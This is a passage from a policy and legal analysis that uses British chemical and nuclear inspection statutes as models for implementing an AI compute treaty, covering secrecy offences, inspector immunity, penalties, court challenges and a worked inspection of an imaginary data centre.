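The exercise also tested a way to handle equipment that one side doesn't trust. The inspectors chose two sets of the host's seals at random, took one set away to dismantle, and watched the host's staff fit the other. This gave both sides some confidence, although they lost sight of the second set at times. An AI treaty could reverse the roles. The treaty body could bring ten identical network recorders, and the company could choose five to take apart to look for hidden transmitters before inspectors installed any of the others.

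### Disclosure offences

Section 32 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it a crime to disclose information about a particular business if it was obtained under the Act or the Convention. Section 6 of the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* creates a similar offence for information obtained under that Act or the Additional Protocol. The maximum sentence for each is two years in prison.

Both Acts allow disclosure in the following cases:

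- The business consents.
- The disclosure is for the purposes of the Act or the treaty.
- It is for a criminal investigation or prosecution.
- It helps to enforce import or export restrictions.
- It helps to deal with an emergency that endangers the public.
- It helps to protect national security.

The 1996 Act also allows disclosure to the International Court of Justice in a dispute about the Convention. Under the 2000 Act, repeating information that has already lawfully become public is not an offence. The Energy Act 2013 has separate rules for information held by the ONR.

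These exceptions are broad. The criminal exception covers any offence, however minor, so officials could pass on evidence they found during a treaty inspection even if it had nothing to do with the treaty. The national security exception could let them give a company's training methods to the intelligence agencies without telling the company. A government might want a foreign AI developer's methods much more than a paint factory's. An AI Act should limit the criminal exception to serious offences and have an independent commissioner review disclosures made for national security.

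The protection lasts only "so long as the business or activity continues to be carried on". A closed chemical company's old production figures may not matter much, but a failed AI start-up's model may be its most valuable remaining asset, and the liquidator may want to sell it. The model could also still be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. An AI Act should protect the information for as long as it has commercial value or poses a security risk, even if the business has closed.

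The offences also cover only disclosure. An official who secretly copied a model and used it at home, or carelessly left it where a thief could find it, might not have disclosed anything. Unauthorised copying and reckless handling should be separate offences.

Companies can't easily start a prosecution, because outside Scotland a prosecution under section 32 needs the consent of the Secretary of State, whose own officials may have leaked the information. The 2000 Act has no such requirement. For AI, the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service in England and Wales and is independent of the department, would be a better person to make the decision.

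### Immunity and waiver

Section 27 of the 1996 Act gives inspectors many of a diplomat's protections. The police can't arrest them or search their belongings, and the courts can't try them for a crime. The samples and approved equipment they carry are "inviolable", so officials can't search or seize them. Without these rules, a government could arrest an inspector on a pretext or tamper with a sample before it reached the laboratory. The 2000 Act contains no immunities, because IAEA inspectors receive theirs under separate legislation.

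An OPCW inspector who sells a British company's secret formula in Britain during the inspection has probably committed an offence under section 32, but Britain can't prosecute unless the OPCW's Director-General waives the inspector's immunity. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* allow a waiver if immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the Convention's work. Section 27 then requires someone to deliver notice of the waiver to the inspector in person.

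An inspector who sells a secret after returning to The Hague probably commits no offence under British law if the disclosure takes place entirely in the Netherlands. The 1996 Act expressly applies its main ban on chemical weapons to acts abroad but has no similar provision for section 32. Britain would therefore have to rely on the Dutch authorities or the OPCW. Immunity may be a lesser obstacle, because after an inspector leaves Britain it covers only official acts, and selling a secret is presumably not one.

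The National Security Act 2023 fills part of this gap. It allows up to 14 years in prison for obtaining, copying or disclosing a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, and it can cover conduct abroad. It could be used to prosecute an inspector who spied for a government, unless immunity prevented a trial, but not one who sold the secret to a private competitor. An AI Act could make its own copying and disclosure offences apply worldwide, at least for information obtained in a British inspection.

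Observers are a greater risk than inspectors. In a challenge inspection, citizens of the accusing state can't join the inspection team, but that state can send an observer, who has much the same immunities as the inspectors and may contact its embassy throughout. The observer works for a government, so the OPCW can't discipline or dismiss them. Section 27's procedure for waiving immunity also mentions only members of the inspection team. But Britain can limit the observer's access to the site. If an AI treaty allowed observers, the Act implementing it should keep them out of any room where they could see a company's code or model.

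### How the OPCW deals with leaks

Because British prosecutors may be unable to act, the company depends heavily on the treaty body's own rules. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for information they need and must not record unrelated things they happen to see. They should take as little confidential information as possible from the site, and can leave photographs and plans locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but their duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date.

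The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely sends each country's declarations to the other members so that they can judge its compliance. An AI treaty with the same rule could give nearly 200 governments a list of British data centres and their chips. A better rule would let other governments see only national totals and give site details only to the treaty body's inspectors.

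The OPCW must investigate if its Director-General finds sufficient signs of a breach or a member state alleges one. Its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) reserves waivers of immunity for serious breaches where the investigation has established who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. The sanctions for former staff are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial entitlements, such as those from its provident fund. Similar sanctions might not deter an engineer who had just joined an AI company for several times the salary.

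The company also has no clear route to compensation. The annex says the OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches. A special commission can consider disputes between a member state and the organisation, but a company can't bring a case, and the commission's recommendations are not binding. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality, Eighth Report* (1995) did not settle how countries would prosecute an inspector whose immunity had been waived, or who would compensate the victims. Over two decades later, the OPCW policy still left member states to decide on prosecutions case by case and did not provide for compensation.

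The best-known breach concerned the OPCW's investigation of the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria. In May 2019, an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group that disputed the official account, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The Deputy Director-General led the inquiry with help from two outside investigators (Melono, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, 2020).

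After about seven months, the inquiry found that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. Both declined to take part, so the investigators relied on 29 other witnesses. One had left the organisation in August 2018 but kept contacting staff about the case. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported that both former inspectors might face legal action.

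This leak shows how little power the OPCW has over people who have left. It did not involve a company's trade secrets, so it is weak evidence of how often inspectors steal those. The two men's supporters regarded them as whistle-blowers, and an AI treaty would face similar disputes if inspectors thought their managers had ignored evidence of a dangerous model. The treaty should give inspectors an independent body to report such concerns to, so that publishing confidential material is not their only option.

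The British government should compensate AI companies for proven losses from a leak, as well as for the cost of challenge inspections that find no violation. The 1996 Act's power to reimburse expenditure does not clearly cover the lost value of a secret. Compensation would probably need a cap, since a stolen frontier model could be worth billions of pounds.

### Why model weights need stricter rules

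A chemical sample can reveal what a plant makes, but rarely everything a competitor would need to copy the process. If inspectors test only for listed chemicals, they learn even less. By contrast, a copy of an AI model's weights works as well as the original, which may have cost hundreds of millions of pounds to train. The weights are also easy to steal for someone with access, because a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

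An AI Act should concentrate on preventing anyone from copying the weights, because prosecuting the thief would not recover the copies. The weights are so large that a strict limit on a monitoring device's outgoing data would make them very slow to steal. At a megabyte a second, the device could leak the whole model in 23 days. At a kilobyte a second, the leak would take about 63 years, or 16 if the thief compressed the model to a quarter of its size. A kilobyte a second is still enough to send about 30 digital fingerprints every second, so the limit would not prevent useful monitoring.

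Training methods are harder to protect, because an engineer can remember a valuable idea without copying anything. Checking notepads, as in the 2010 exercise, would catch only what inspectors wrote down. The treaty should also limit how many inspectors see source code, and bar those inspectors from working for AI developers for perhaps two years after they leave the inspectorate. A longer ban would protect more but make it even harder to recruit specialists.

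### Which rules need new clauses

The existing Acts would support some protections for AI companies, but nearly all would need additional wording.

| Possible rule | What the Acts already provide | What an AI Act should add |
|---|---|---|
| No copies of weights leave the site | Inspectors have only the rights in the treaty | An express ban on copying or removing weights |
| Inspection equipment stays behind | The 1996 Act covers maintaining and replacing instruments | An exception to inviolability for equipment that can store data |
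| Checks take place in a jointly trusted facility | The 1996 Act lets ministers name the area for an inspection | A duty to bring data there, and rules on security and deletion |
| Inspectors obey export controls | Disclosures for the treaty override some secrecy duties | A standing licence for agreed test results, but not for weights |
| Inspectors protect personal data | The disclosure offences may cover some of it | Limits on viewing it and sending it abroad |
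| Inspectors don't read customers' data | The disclosure offences cover any business's information | A ban on opening customers' files without specific approval |

The ban on copying needs to be in the AI inspection Act itself. The OPCW's rule about keeping sensitive material on site is in the Convention's confidentiality annex, but the inspection sections of the 1996 Act refer only to the verification annex. A company would therefore struggle to enforce the rule in a British court. If the AI inspection Act expressly banned copying, an inspector who copied a model would clearly be acting without authority, and the escort would have firm grounds to refuse a request to connect a storage device.

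Inviolability conflicts most directly with protecting secrets. Under section 27, an inspector could leave with a copied model on an approved laptop, and British officials would have no right to examine the laptop. When inspectors leave the country, officials can check that each item is the same one the team brought in, but this would not reveal what was on its drive. The treaty and the Act should both require any device connected to the company's computers to stay on site until the two sides have wiped or destroyed its storage together. Changing only the Act would put Britain in breach of the treaty. Inspectors should also have to pass through the same security scanners as the company's staff.

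A facility that both sides trust, like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, would reduce the need for inspectors to handle weights. Ministers could probably name the facility in an authorisation under wording like that of the 1996 Act. But the power to inspect a place doesn't clearly oblige a company to send its most valuable data there. The new Act should create that duty, and require both sides to confirm afterwards that they have deleted the data. It would be safer for Britain to own the building and guard it jointly with the treaty body. If the treaty body owned it, the building might be inviolable, so the police might need permission to investigate a theft there.

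Sending the data to a facility abroad could require an export licence, because British export controls can cover software and technical information sent electronically. Whether a model needs a licence depends on what it can do and where it is being sent. Officials could not complete a normal licence application in the 12 or 24 hours before an inspection, so the government should approve the permitted kinds of test result in advance. The 2000 Act is the better starting point for an AI Act because it lifts any "restriction on disclosure" when information goes to the IAEA under the treaty. The 1996 Act lifts only an "obligation not to disclose", which is less likely to include an export ban. Even the broader wording leaves some doubt, so an AI Act should name export controls.

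Personal data raises a similar problem, because training data and chatbot logs can contain names, medical details and private messages. British data protection law restricts sending such data to international organisations, much as it does to other countries. Inspectors would usually not need to take the data away. They could count chip-hours from usage logs that identified customers by a code, and use the company's own screens to examine the few records that needed closer attention.

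Shared machines make this harder, because one server may hold many customers' data. Section 32 would protect their business secrets as well as the data centre's, and only the customer to whom the information relates could consent to its disclosure. It is less clear whether the section covers an individual's private conversation with a chatbot, since that may not relate to a "business or other activity". The section also restricts only disclosure, so it does not stop an inspector from reading the information.

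An AI Act should let inspectors see logs of which customers used the chips and for how long. Inspectors should be able to open customers' files only if the logs suggested an undeclared training run and an independent official approved. The official could exclude a law firm's confidential advice or a hospital's patient records. The cloud company should tell affected customers once the inspection ended, unless this would warn someone still under investigation.

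## Obstruction, force and the courts

Most companies would probably admit AI inspectors if the law protected their secrets. If a company refused, officials with powers like those in the existing Acts could prosecute it, ask the police to force entry or apply for a search warrant. These powers would get inspectors into a data centre but might not give them access to its computers. Under the existing Acts, the penalty for keeping inspectors out is only a fine.

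### Offences and penalties

Making a banned weapon can lead to life in prison, but interfering with an inspection can't lead to prison. In the table, "two years" means up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The 1998 Act's offences are not in force.

| Offence | 1974 Act | 1996 Act | 1998 Act | 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The banned act itself | Life | Life | Life | None |
| Using Schedule 1 chemicals without a licence | None | Fine | None | None |
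| Lying in answer to an official notice | None | Two years | None | Two years |
| Lying to an inspector in person | None | No specific offence | No specific offence | Two years |
| Ignoring an official notice | None | Fine | None | Fine |
| Obstructing inspectors | None | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Tampering with inspectors' instruments | None | Fine | No specific offence | Fine |

Obstructing an IAEA inspector under the 1978 Act also carries only a fine. Under the 2018 Act, ministers create offences through regulations.

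Some of these penalties would be poor models for AI. The existing offence most like training a model without a licence is unlicensed use of a nerve agent for research, which carries only a fine. A developer might treat a fine as part of the cost of training. Tampering would also be more serious than at a chemical plant, because disconnecting a network recorder for a weekend could hide a large part of an illegal run. Unlicensed training and tampering should both be punishable by imprisonment.

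Parliament has already raised the fine for obstruction once. In the Lords debate on the 1991 Act (Hansard, 1991), the Labour peer Lord Richard called the maximum of £400 "almost derisory". The minister, Lord Reay, replied that this was the normal maximum for obstructing the police. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine.

Parliament also changed its approach to lying. In the Commons debate on the 1991 Act, the Labour MP Harry Cohen asked for an offence of misleading inspectors (Hansard, 1991), and he later proposed one for the 1996 Act. The minister, Phillip Oppenheim, resisted, giving the example of a plant worker, not under oath, who gives a careless answer to a foreign inspector with imperfect English (Hansard, 1995). He said that ministers would still prosecute significant deception and that it could count as obstruction. Adam Ingram, for Labour,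 pointed out that the amendment covered only people who knowingly misled inspectors, and objected to treating commercial confidentiality as an excuse. Cohen withdrew the amendment.

Five years later the UK Parliament created such an offence for IAEA inspections. It covers statements that are false or misleading "in a material particular", if the speaker knows this or is reckless about it. The materiality requirement answers most of Oppenheim's concern, because it excludes trivial slips. An AI Act should use the same wording, since inspectors would depend heavily on engineers to explain logs and code.

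### Who is liable and who decides to prosecute

Like the 1974 Act, the 1996, 1998 and 2000 Acts can make a director or manager guilty along with the company. "Manager" probably has a narrow meaning here. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a similar clause in fire safety law applied only to people with real authority over the company's policy, and so did not cover a bookshop's assistant general manager. A data centre's shift manager would probably not be liable for the company's decisions, but could still be guilty of personally obstructing an inspector.

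The executives who decide to refuse an inspection may be in California. Britain's extradition treaty with the United States covers only offences punishable by a year or more in prison in both countries, so Britain could not have them extradited for an offence punishable only by a fine. A maximum sentence of two years would meet that requirement in Britain, but American law would also need an equivalent offence.

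Prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent for the offences that carry a life sentence under the 1996 and 1998 Acts. For every other offence under the 1996 Act, including obstruction, they need the Secretary of State's consent, except in Scotland. The 2000 Act has no consent rule, so it allows private prosecutions. For AI, it would be better for the Director of Public Prosecutions to decide whether to give consent, as with leaks of company information.

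The best-known prosecutions under the 1996 Act concerned ricin, not inspections. In 2010 a court jailed Ian Davison, a white supremacist from County Durham, for ten years for offences that included making ricin. In 2015 a court jailed Mohammed Ali, from Liverpool, for eight years for trying to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent posing as a seller. There is no well-known case of a company facing trial for obstructing treaty inspectors, so it is hard to predict how large a fine a court would impose.

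### Two routes through a locked door

Inspectors and their escorts have no power under these Acts to break into a building during an inspection. Under the 1996 Act, the escort can ask a police officer for help, and the officer may use reasonable force. Under the 2000 Act, the IAEA inspector can also ask the police directly. Under either Act, the officer "may" help but does not have to.

Inspectors can force open a door but not an encrypted disk, and cutting the power could erase evidence in the chips' memory. They would need a password or an engineer's cooperation, and refusing a request to help carries only a fine. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, officials who obtain encrypted material through a statutory power such as seizure or inspection can order someone to unlock it or hand over the key, usually with a judge's permission. Disobeying can bring two years in prison,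 or five in a national security case. An AI Act should expressly extend this power to treaty inspections.

The second route is a search warrant from a magistrate. Warrants under the later Acts broadly follow the 1974 Act's but differ in ways that matter for AI.

| | 1996 Act | 1998 Act | 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspicion | An offence on the premises, past, present or imminent, or evidence of one | The same | Evidence of an offence on the premises |
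| Who carries out the search | Someone acting for the Secretary of State | The same | An ONR officer |
| What they can examine | Documents, devices, equipment and substances on site | Much the same | Anything on site, and electronic information "accessible from the premises" |
| Who can search people | The official, or someone the official asks | Police only | Police only |
| Specific offence of obstructing the search | None | None | Yes, with a fine |

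A warrant under any of the three Acts lasts a month and allows forced entry. The 2000 Act is the best model for examining computers, because its wording, like that of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, covers data stored elsewhere. An officer can also require the company to produce the data in a form that people can read and copy. The 1996 Act is better for prevention, because a magistrate can issue a warrant when someone is about to commit an offence. An AI Act should combine the two, so that officials can search before a large illegal run begins.

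Officials can use the two routes together. A company that refuses, without a reasonable excuse, to help an inspection commits an offence under the 1996 Act, so its refusal may give a magistrate grounds for a warrant. But, as under the 1974 Act, the warrant would give the treaty body's inspectors no separate right to inspect. The AI treaty and its implementing Act should specify whether a visit under a warrant counts as an inspection and whether the treaty body can use the findings.

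### Seizing and destroying weapons

Unlike the nuclear Acts, the 1996 Act lets ministers destroy a suspected weapon without waiting for a conviction. If the Secretary of State suspects that an object is a chemical weapon, he or she can serve a notice ordering the holder to keep it and inviting arguments that it is harmless. If the Secretary of State has reasonable cause to believe that it is a weapon, officials can enter the premises with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant, make it safe and take it away, even if no notice has been sent.

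The government then has a year to decide whether to destroy the object. During the first six months it must notify the previous holder, and anyone else whose interests would suffer, and invite objections. During the second six months the Secretary of State can order the object's destruction after considering those objections. If there is no such order by the end of the year, the government must return the object.

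Similar rules cover equipment and buildings for making chemical weapons. The Secretary of State can issue a notice forbidding the holder of suspicious equipment from using or altering it before a specified date. A second notice can require the owner to alter or destroy the equipment, or demolish the building. If the owner doesn't comply, officials can get a warrant, do the work themselves and recover the cost from the owner.

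Oppenheim described the compensation for destroyed objects as "limited" when introducing the Bill, according to Hansard (1995). The High Court can award it to someone who lost money because of the destruction but never received a notice, unless the destruction would have gone ahead anyway. Someone who received a notice and objected unsuccessfully gets nothing under these sections.

For AI, the power to forbid use is probably the most valuable part. A similar notice could make a developer pause a training run while inspectors checked whether it was legal. Under a power to require alterations, the authority could order a company to slow the connections between its chips so that they could no longer train a large model efficiently.

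Destroying the model itself would be much less reliable, because other copies might survive. Officials might also mistakenly destroy a model worth billions of pounds. A judge should therefore approve any deletion, and the authority should keep an encrypted copy until the developer's right of appeal has expired, unless keeping one would be too dangerous.

The one-year timetable would also be expensive if applied to AI. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 4,000 chips idle for six months would cost about $35 million. The chips may belong to a cloud company that knew nothing of its customer's plans. A judge should review any pause within a few days, and the government should compensate innocent owners whether or not it sent them a notice.

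### The bar on court challenges

Under section 25(8) of the 1996 Act, nobody can question an authorisation's validity in court until the inspection has ended. A company that thinks an authorisation is unlawful therefore can't seek an injunction to stop the inspection, as it normally would. Section 25(9) bars any other proceedings that would prevent, delay or affect the inspection. The ban covers any document "purporting" to be an authorisation, so a company can't escape it by arguing that the document was invalid from the start.

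The UK Parliament first used this bar in the 1991 Act for challenge inspections. Lord Reay explained that, under the treaty's time limits, the owner of the premises would have no time to argue in court before inspectors arrived. The right to refuse access also belonged to the government, not the owner. A minister gave the Commons the same explanation about time.

The argument is fairly strong for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can come at 12 hours' notice, as a minister told peers (Hansard, 1996). A High Court judge is on duty at all hours and could hear an urgent application. But if the judge delayed the inspection by even two days to hear both sides, the company would have time to remove the evidence.

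The argument is much weaker for routine inspections, to which the 1996 Act extended the bar. Many chemical plants receive five days' notice, which is enough for a short hearing. Ministers did not have to defend the extension in committee, where MPs discussed a drafting amendment and chemical licences (Hansard, 1995) and peers approved the clause without debate (Hansard, 1996). The test ban Act has the same bar, although an inspection under that treaty could take up to 96 hours to begin (Hansard, 1997).

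The 2000 Act has no such bar. A company could in theory ask a court to stop an IAEA inspection, though the ONR can issue a certificate to settle whether a visitor is a genuine inspector. In the Commons debate on that certificate, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis said that challenging an inspector's credentials would delay the inspection and make it less effective. IAEA inspectors have worked in Britain for decades without a general bar, which suggests that companies rarely want to go to court. AI companies might be more willing to, since they have more valuable secrets and plenty of money for lawyers.

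The bar also treats companies that cooperate worse than those that refuse. A company that admits inspectors can't go to court until they have seen its secrets, but one that refuses may be able to argue at its trial, after the inspection has ended, that the authorisation was invalid. If that defence fails, it pays a fine. The House of Lords allowed this kind of defence in *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), a prosecution for smoking on a train.

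### Whether the courts would accept the bar

British judges are reluctant to let Parliament exempt official decisions from judicial review. In the leading modern case, the campaign group Privacy International challenged a tribunal's ruling on the warrants that intelligence agencies use to hack computers. The relevant Act provided that no court could question the tribunal's decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". In 2019 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the High Court could still correct the tribunal's legal errors.

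Section 25 would probably survive a similar challenge. It delays a court case instead of preventing one, and the word "purporting" covers invalid authorisations more clearly than the wording in the *Privacy International* case covered invalid decisions. In 2023 the High Court also upheld a newer, more explicit restriction on judicial review, in a case about immigration appeals.

A judge might still interpret section 25 narrowly, for example by holding that it doesn't protect an authorisation for something that is not really an inspection. The tribunal in *Privacy International* was a judicial body, whereas no judge examines an authorisation before inspectors enter. Judges have also accepted laws that give people six weeks to challenge a decision and then close the courts to them, but section 25 does the reverse, closing the courts when a challenge could do the most good.

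The company could also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998. If the courts could not interpret the bar compatibly with the Convention, they could declare it incompatible, but it would remain in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

The right to privacy covers business premises. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after French officials had raided 56 companies without a judge's approval. *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014) is closer to a refused inspection, because Czech competition officials had fined a bakery company for not cooperating fully with an inspection they carried out without a court order. The court found a violation because no judge had properly reviewed the inspection afterwards. The case suggests that a prompt and thorough review after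 entry can make up for the lack of a warrant, so an AI Act should guarantee such a review.

The right to property allows governments to control how owners use their possessions, provided they strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's interests. Stopping a company's chips for three days would probably meet this test. Deleting its model without compensation might not, especially if the company had broken no law.

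The right to a court allows some restrictions, and a delay of a few days is unlikely to breach it. But the conclusive certificates in these Acts are a possible weakness. In *Tinnelly v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a minister's certificate had ended a construction company's discrimination claim without an independent judge examining the facts. A certificate that only confirmed an inspector's identity would restrict the right less, but an AI Act could still let a judge check it after the visit.

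Under the right to silence, as applied in *Saunders*, prosecutors should not use an engineer's compelled answers to prove that the engineer committed an offence. They can generally use logs, code and other material that existed before the questioning. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to refuse an escort's request without a "reasonable excuse", but doesn't specify whether fear of self-incrimination counts as one. An AI Act could require engineers to answer inspectors' questions and ban the use of those answers against them, except in a prosecution for lying.

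### When the monitoring is permanent

The bar lasts until the inspection ends, which for a normal challenge inspection is no more than 84 hours after it begins. If an AI Act treated a network recorder's five years in a data centre as a single inspection, the company would have to wait more than 500 times as long for the bar to end. By then the recorder might have slowed the company's network every day, or sent out information that the treaty did not allow it to send.

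The government's original justification would no longer apply either. Officials would plan permanent monitoring months in advance, so a court would have time to hear objections before engineers installed anything. A hearing about an existing recorder would not give the company time to hide evidence, because the recorder could keep recording until the judge decided.

A better rule would apply the bar only to short-notice entry, and only for the first three or four days. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue an urgent interception warrant immediately, but an independent judicial commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. An AI Act could use the same procedure for challenge inspections, with private hearings to protect the company's secrets and any intelligence behind the request.

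The judge should approve the installation of permanent equipment beforehand and review it every year. If the company objected to a particular kind of data, the recording device could store that data in encrypted form until the judge ruled. This would preserve the evidence for inspectors without making the company reveal a secret before the judge had heard its objection.

### Whether the penalties would deter an AI company

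The Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine for obstructing chemical inspectors, so the legal maximum is not what makes the penalty look weak beside those in digital law. In a 2015 case about Thames Water, the Court of Appeal said that the worst environmental offences by very large companies could justify fines above £100 million. But fines on that scale are rare and take years to impose. Southern Water received a £90 million fine in 2021 for polluting rivers and coastal waters between 2010 and 2015.

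Digital regulators can impose penalties without a criminal trial, and the maximum rises with the company's worldwide turnover. The table applies four sets of rules to two imaginary companies. It assumes that all their revenue counts and that each law covers them, except where stated.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Company with £20 billion turnover | Start-up with £50 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
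| Online Safety Act 2023 | £18 million or 10%, whichever is greater | £2 billion | £18 million |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | £17.5 million or 4%, whichever is greater | £800 million | £17.5 million |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, for serious breaches | £17 million or 4%, whichever is greater | £800 million | £17 million |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, for withholding information | 1%, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay | £200 million, plus £2.7 million a day | Too small for the law to apply |

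The Data Protection Act is the closest comparison, because its maximum fine applies to a company that refuses to let the Information Commissioner's staff inspect how it handles personal data. But regulators usually impose much less than the maximum. In 2024, for example, Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving the regulator inaccurate information about parental controls.

If a developer expected to gain £1 billion from hiding an illegal training run, a £90 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. A £2 billion penalty would make the plan unprofitable if the developer thought it had more than a 50% chance of paying. Large penalties therefore help only if inspectors are reasonably likely to detect the run or the authority can punish the developer for refusing to cooperate.

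Turnover is also a poor measure of an AI start-up's resources, since it might have almost no revenue and £2 billion worth of chips. The £18 million minimum would be less than 1% of the chips' value. An AI Act could set the maximum at 10% of turnover or 10% of the value of the computing the company controls, whichever is greater. For this start-up, the maximum would be £200 million.

Personal liability would reach executives who regard fines as a business expense. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for "strong sanctions" against companies whose use of AI damages human rights, and Parliament could apply the same principle to obstruction. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's questions, and prosecutors can charge that manager if the company doesn't answer. An AI Act could require each large developer to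 name someone responsible for admitting inspectors, and could make deliberate obstruction punishable by up to two years in prison.

The fastest sanction would be to suspend a company's right to run large computations until it let inspectors in, subject to an urgent appeal. At $2 per chip-hour, the suspension would cost a company with 100,000 chips $4.8 million a day. If the company ignored the order, the authority could require its landlord or cloud provider to disconnect the chips.

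## A worked inspection of a British data centre

An example can show how these powers would fit together and where they would fall short. Suppose Britain has joined an AI treaty that requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and Parliament has passed an Act to implement it. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A company runs a data centre called Northmoor, declares 50,000 AI chips there and rents them to several developers. The treaty, the Act, the site and the events are imaginary, but the sections cited as models are real.

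Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the whole site performs:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A developer that rented every chip would reach the treaty limit in about 58 days.

### Whether the numbers are realistic

The chip speed matches that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. NVIDIA (2024) notes in an earlier data sheet that the speed halves without sparsity, which leaves just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. The 40% is an assumption. At 30% the site would take 77 days to reach the limit, and at 50% it would take 46.

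The number format and chip type matter more. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the site could reach the limit in 29 days. NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, and with 50,000 of them the site would need only 23 days. The declaration would have to give the type of each chip, and the treaty would have to specify how to count 8-bit operations. None of the existing Acts contains a model for that counting rule.

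Northmoor would be one of the largest AI sites in Britain. Nscale announced a data centre at Loughton in Essex with 23,040 GB300s, equivalent to about 58,000 H100s, and called it the UK's largest AI supercomputer. The Loughton site may not open for years. Microsoft had agreed to lease capacity there but withdrew in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that the site's grid power has been delayed until the 2030s. If Britain has only a few sites this large, inspectors could visit each one often.

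### How often inspectors would have to come

If inspectors visited every six months, a developer could complete three 58-day runs between visits. If they came every four weeks, at least two visits would fall within any such run, the first before the run was half finished. That would mean 13 visits a year, compared with about eight at each British nuclear facility that the IAEA selects. The developer could still pause the run and show the inspectors something harmless if it had warning of a visit.

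Visits would be less useful against a slower run on part of the site, because the other chips would be doing ordinary work.

| Chips used | Share of the site | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% | 58 days |
| 25,000 | 50% | 116 days |
| 5,000 | 10% | 19 months |
| 2,640 | 5% | 3 years |

Inspectors would need logs that go back to the start of the run. Logs kept for three years would cover any run that used more than about 2,640 of Northmoor's chips. Section 22(2) of the 1996 Act is a model for the duty to keep records, but the imaginary Act would have to set the period itself.

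Long retention looks affordable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a site with 100,000 chips would need about €22.5 million of hard drives to keep a year of everything it sent to customers, less than 1% of the site's cost. For Northmoor, three years would cost about €34 million. That estimate assumes a very wasteful format, so the real cost could be far lower.

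Scher and colleagues would largely avoid the question of how often to visit, because their draft requires continuous on-site verification of chip use.

### The routine visit: from declaration to server hall

Northmoor's operator first reports its chips to the national authority, under regulations modelled on section 23 of the 1996 Act and notices modelled on section 22. Britain includes the site in its declaration. The treaty body then gives 24 hours' notice of a visit, and the Secretary of State issues an authorisation modelled on section 25. (With a standing right like the one in section 5 of the 2000 Act, the inspectors wouldn't need this document.)

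Before the team arrives, the operator sends it an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends this preparation for American export checks. Section 22 could support a request for these documents. Section 25(4) provides for British officials to escort the team, and section 25(7) lets the operator ask them for a copy of the authorisation.

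The inspectors check the staff against the list of names to guard against impersonation. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

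At Northmoor, inspectors look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test uses the secret key built into a chip to verify the chip's identity while it is running. The operator's staff would have to run this test. The closest model is section 2 of the 1978 Act.

### The chip count

Nobody needs to check all 50,000 chips. Suppose a fraction *p* of the entries in the inventory are false. A randomly chosen entry is then true with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random choices are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is:

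1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of entries that are false | False entries at Northmoor | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 500 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. A site with 500,000 chips would also need about 299 checks to detect false entries if 1% of entries were false. At two minutes a chip, the checks would take one inspector about ten hours.

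Whether 1% is the right target depends on the treaty limit. If Northmoor had secretly moved 500 chips elsewhere, those chips would take nearly 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if 20 similar sites each moved 500 chips to the same place, the 10,000 chips could perform that many in under ten months. Inspectors should therefore choose a sample size for the country as a whole.

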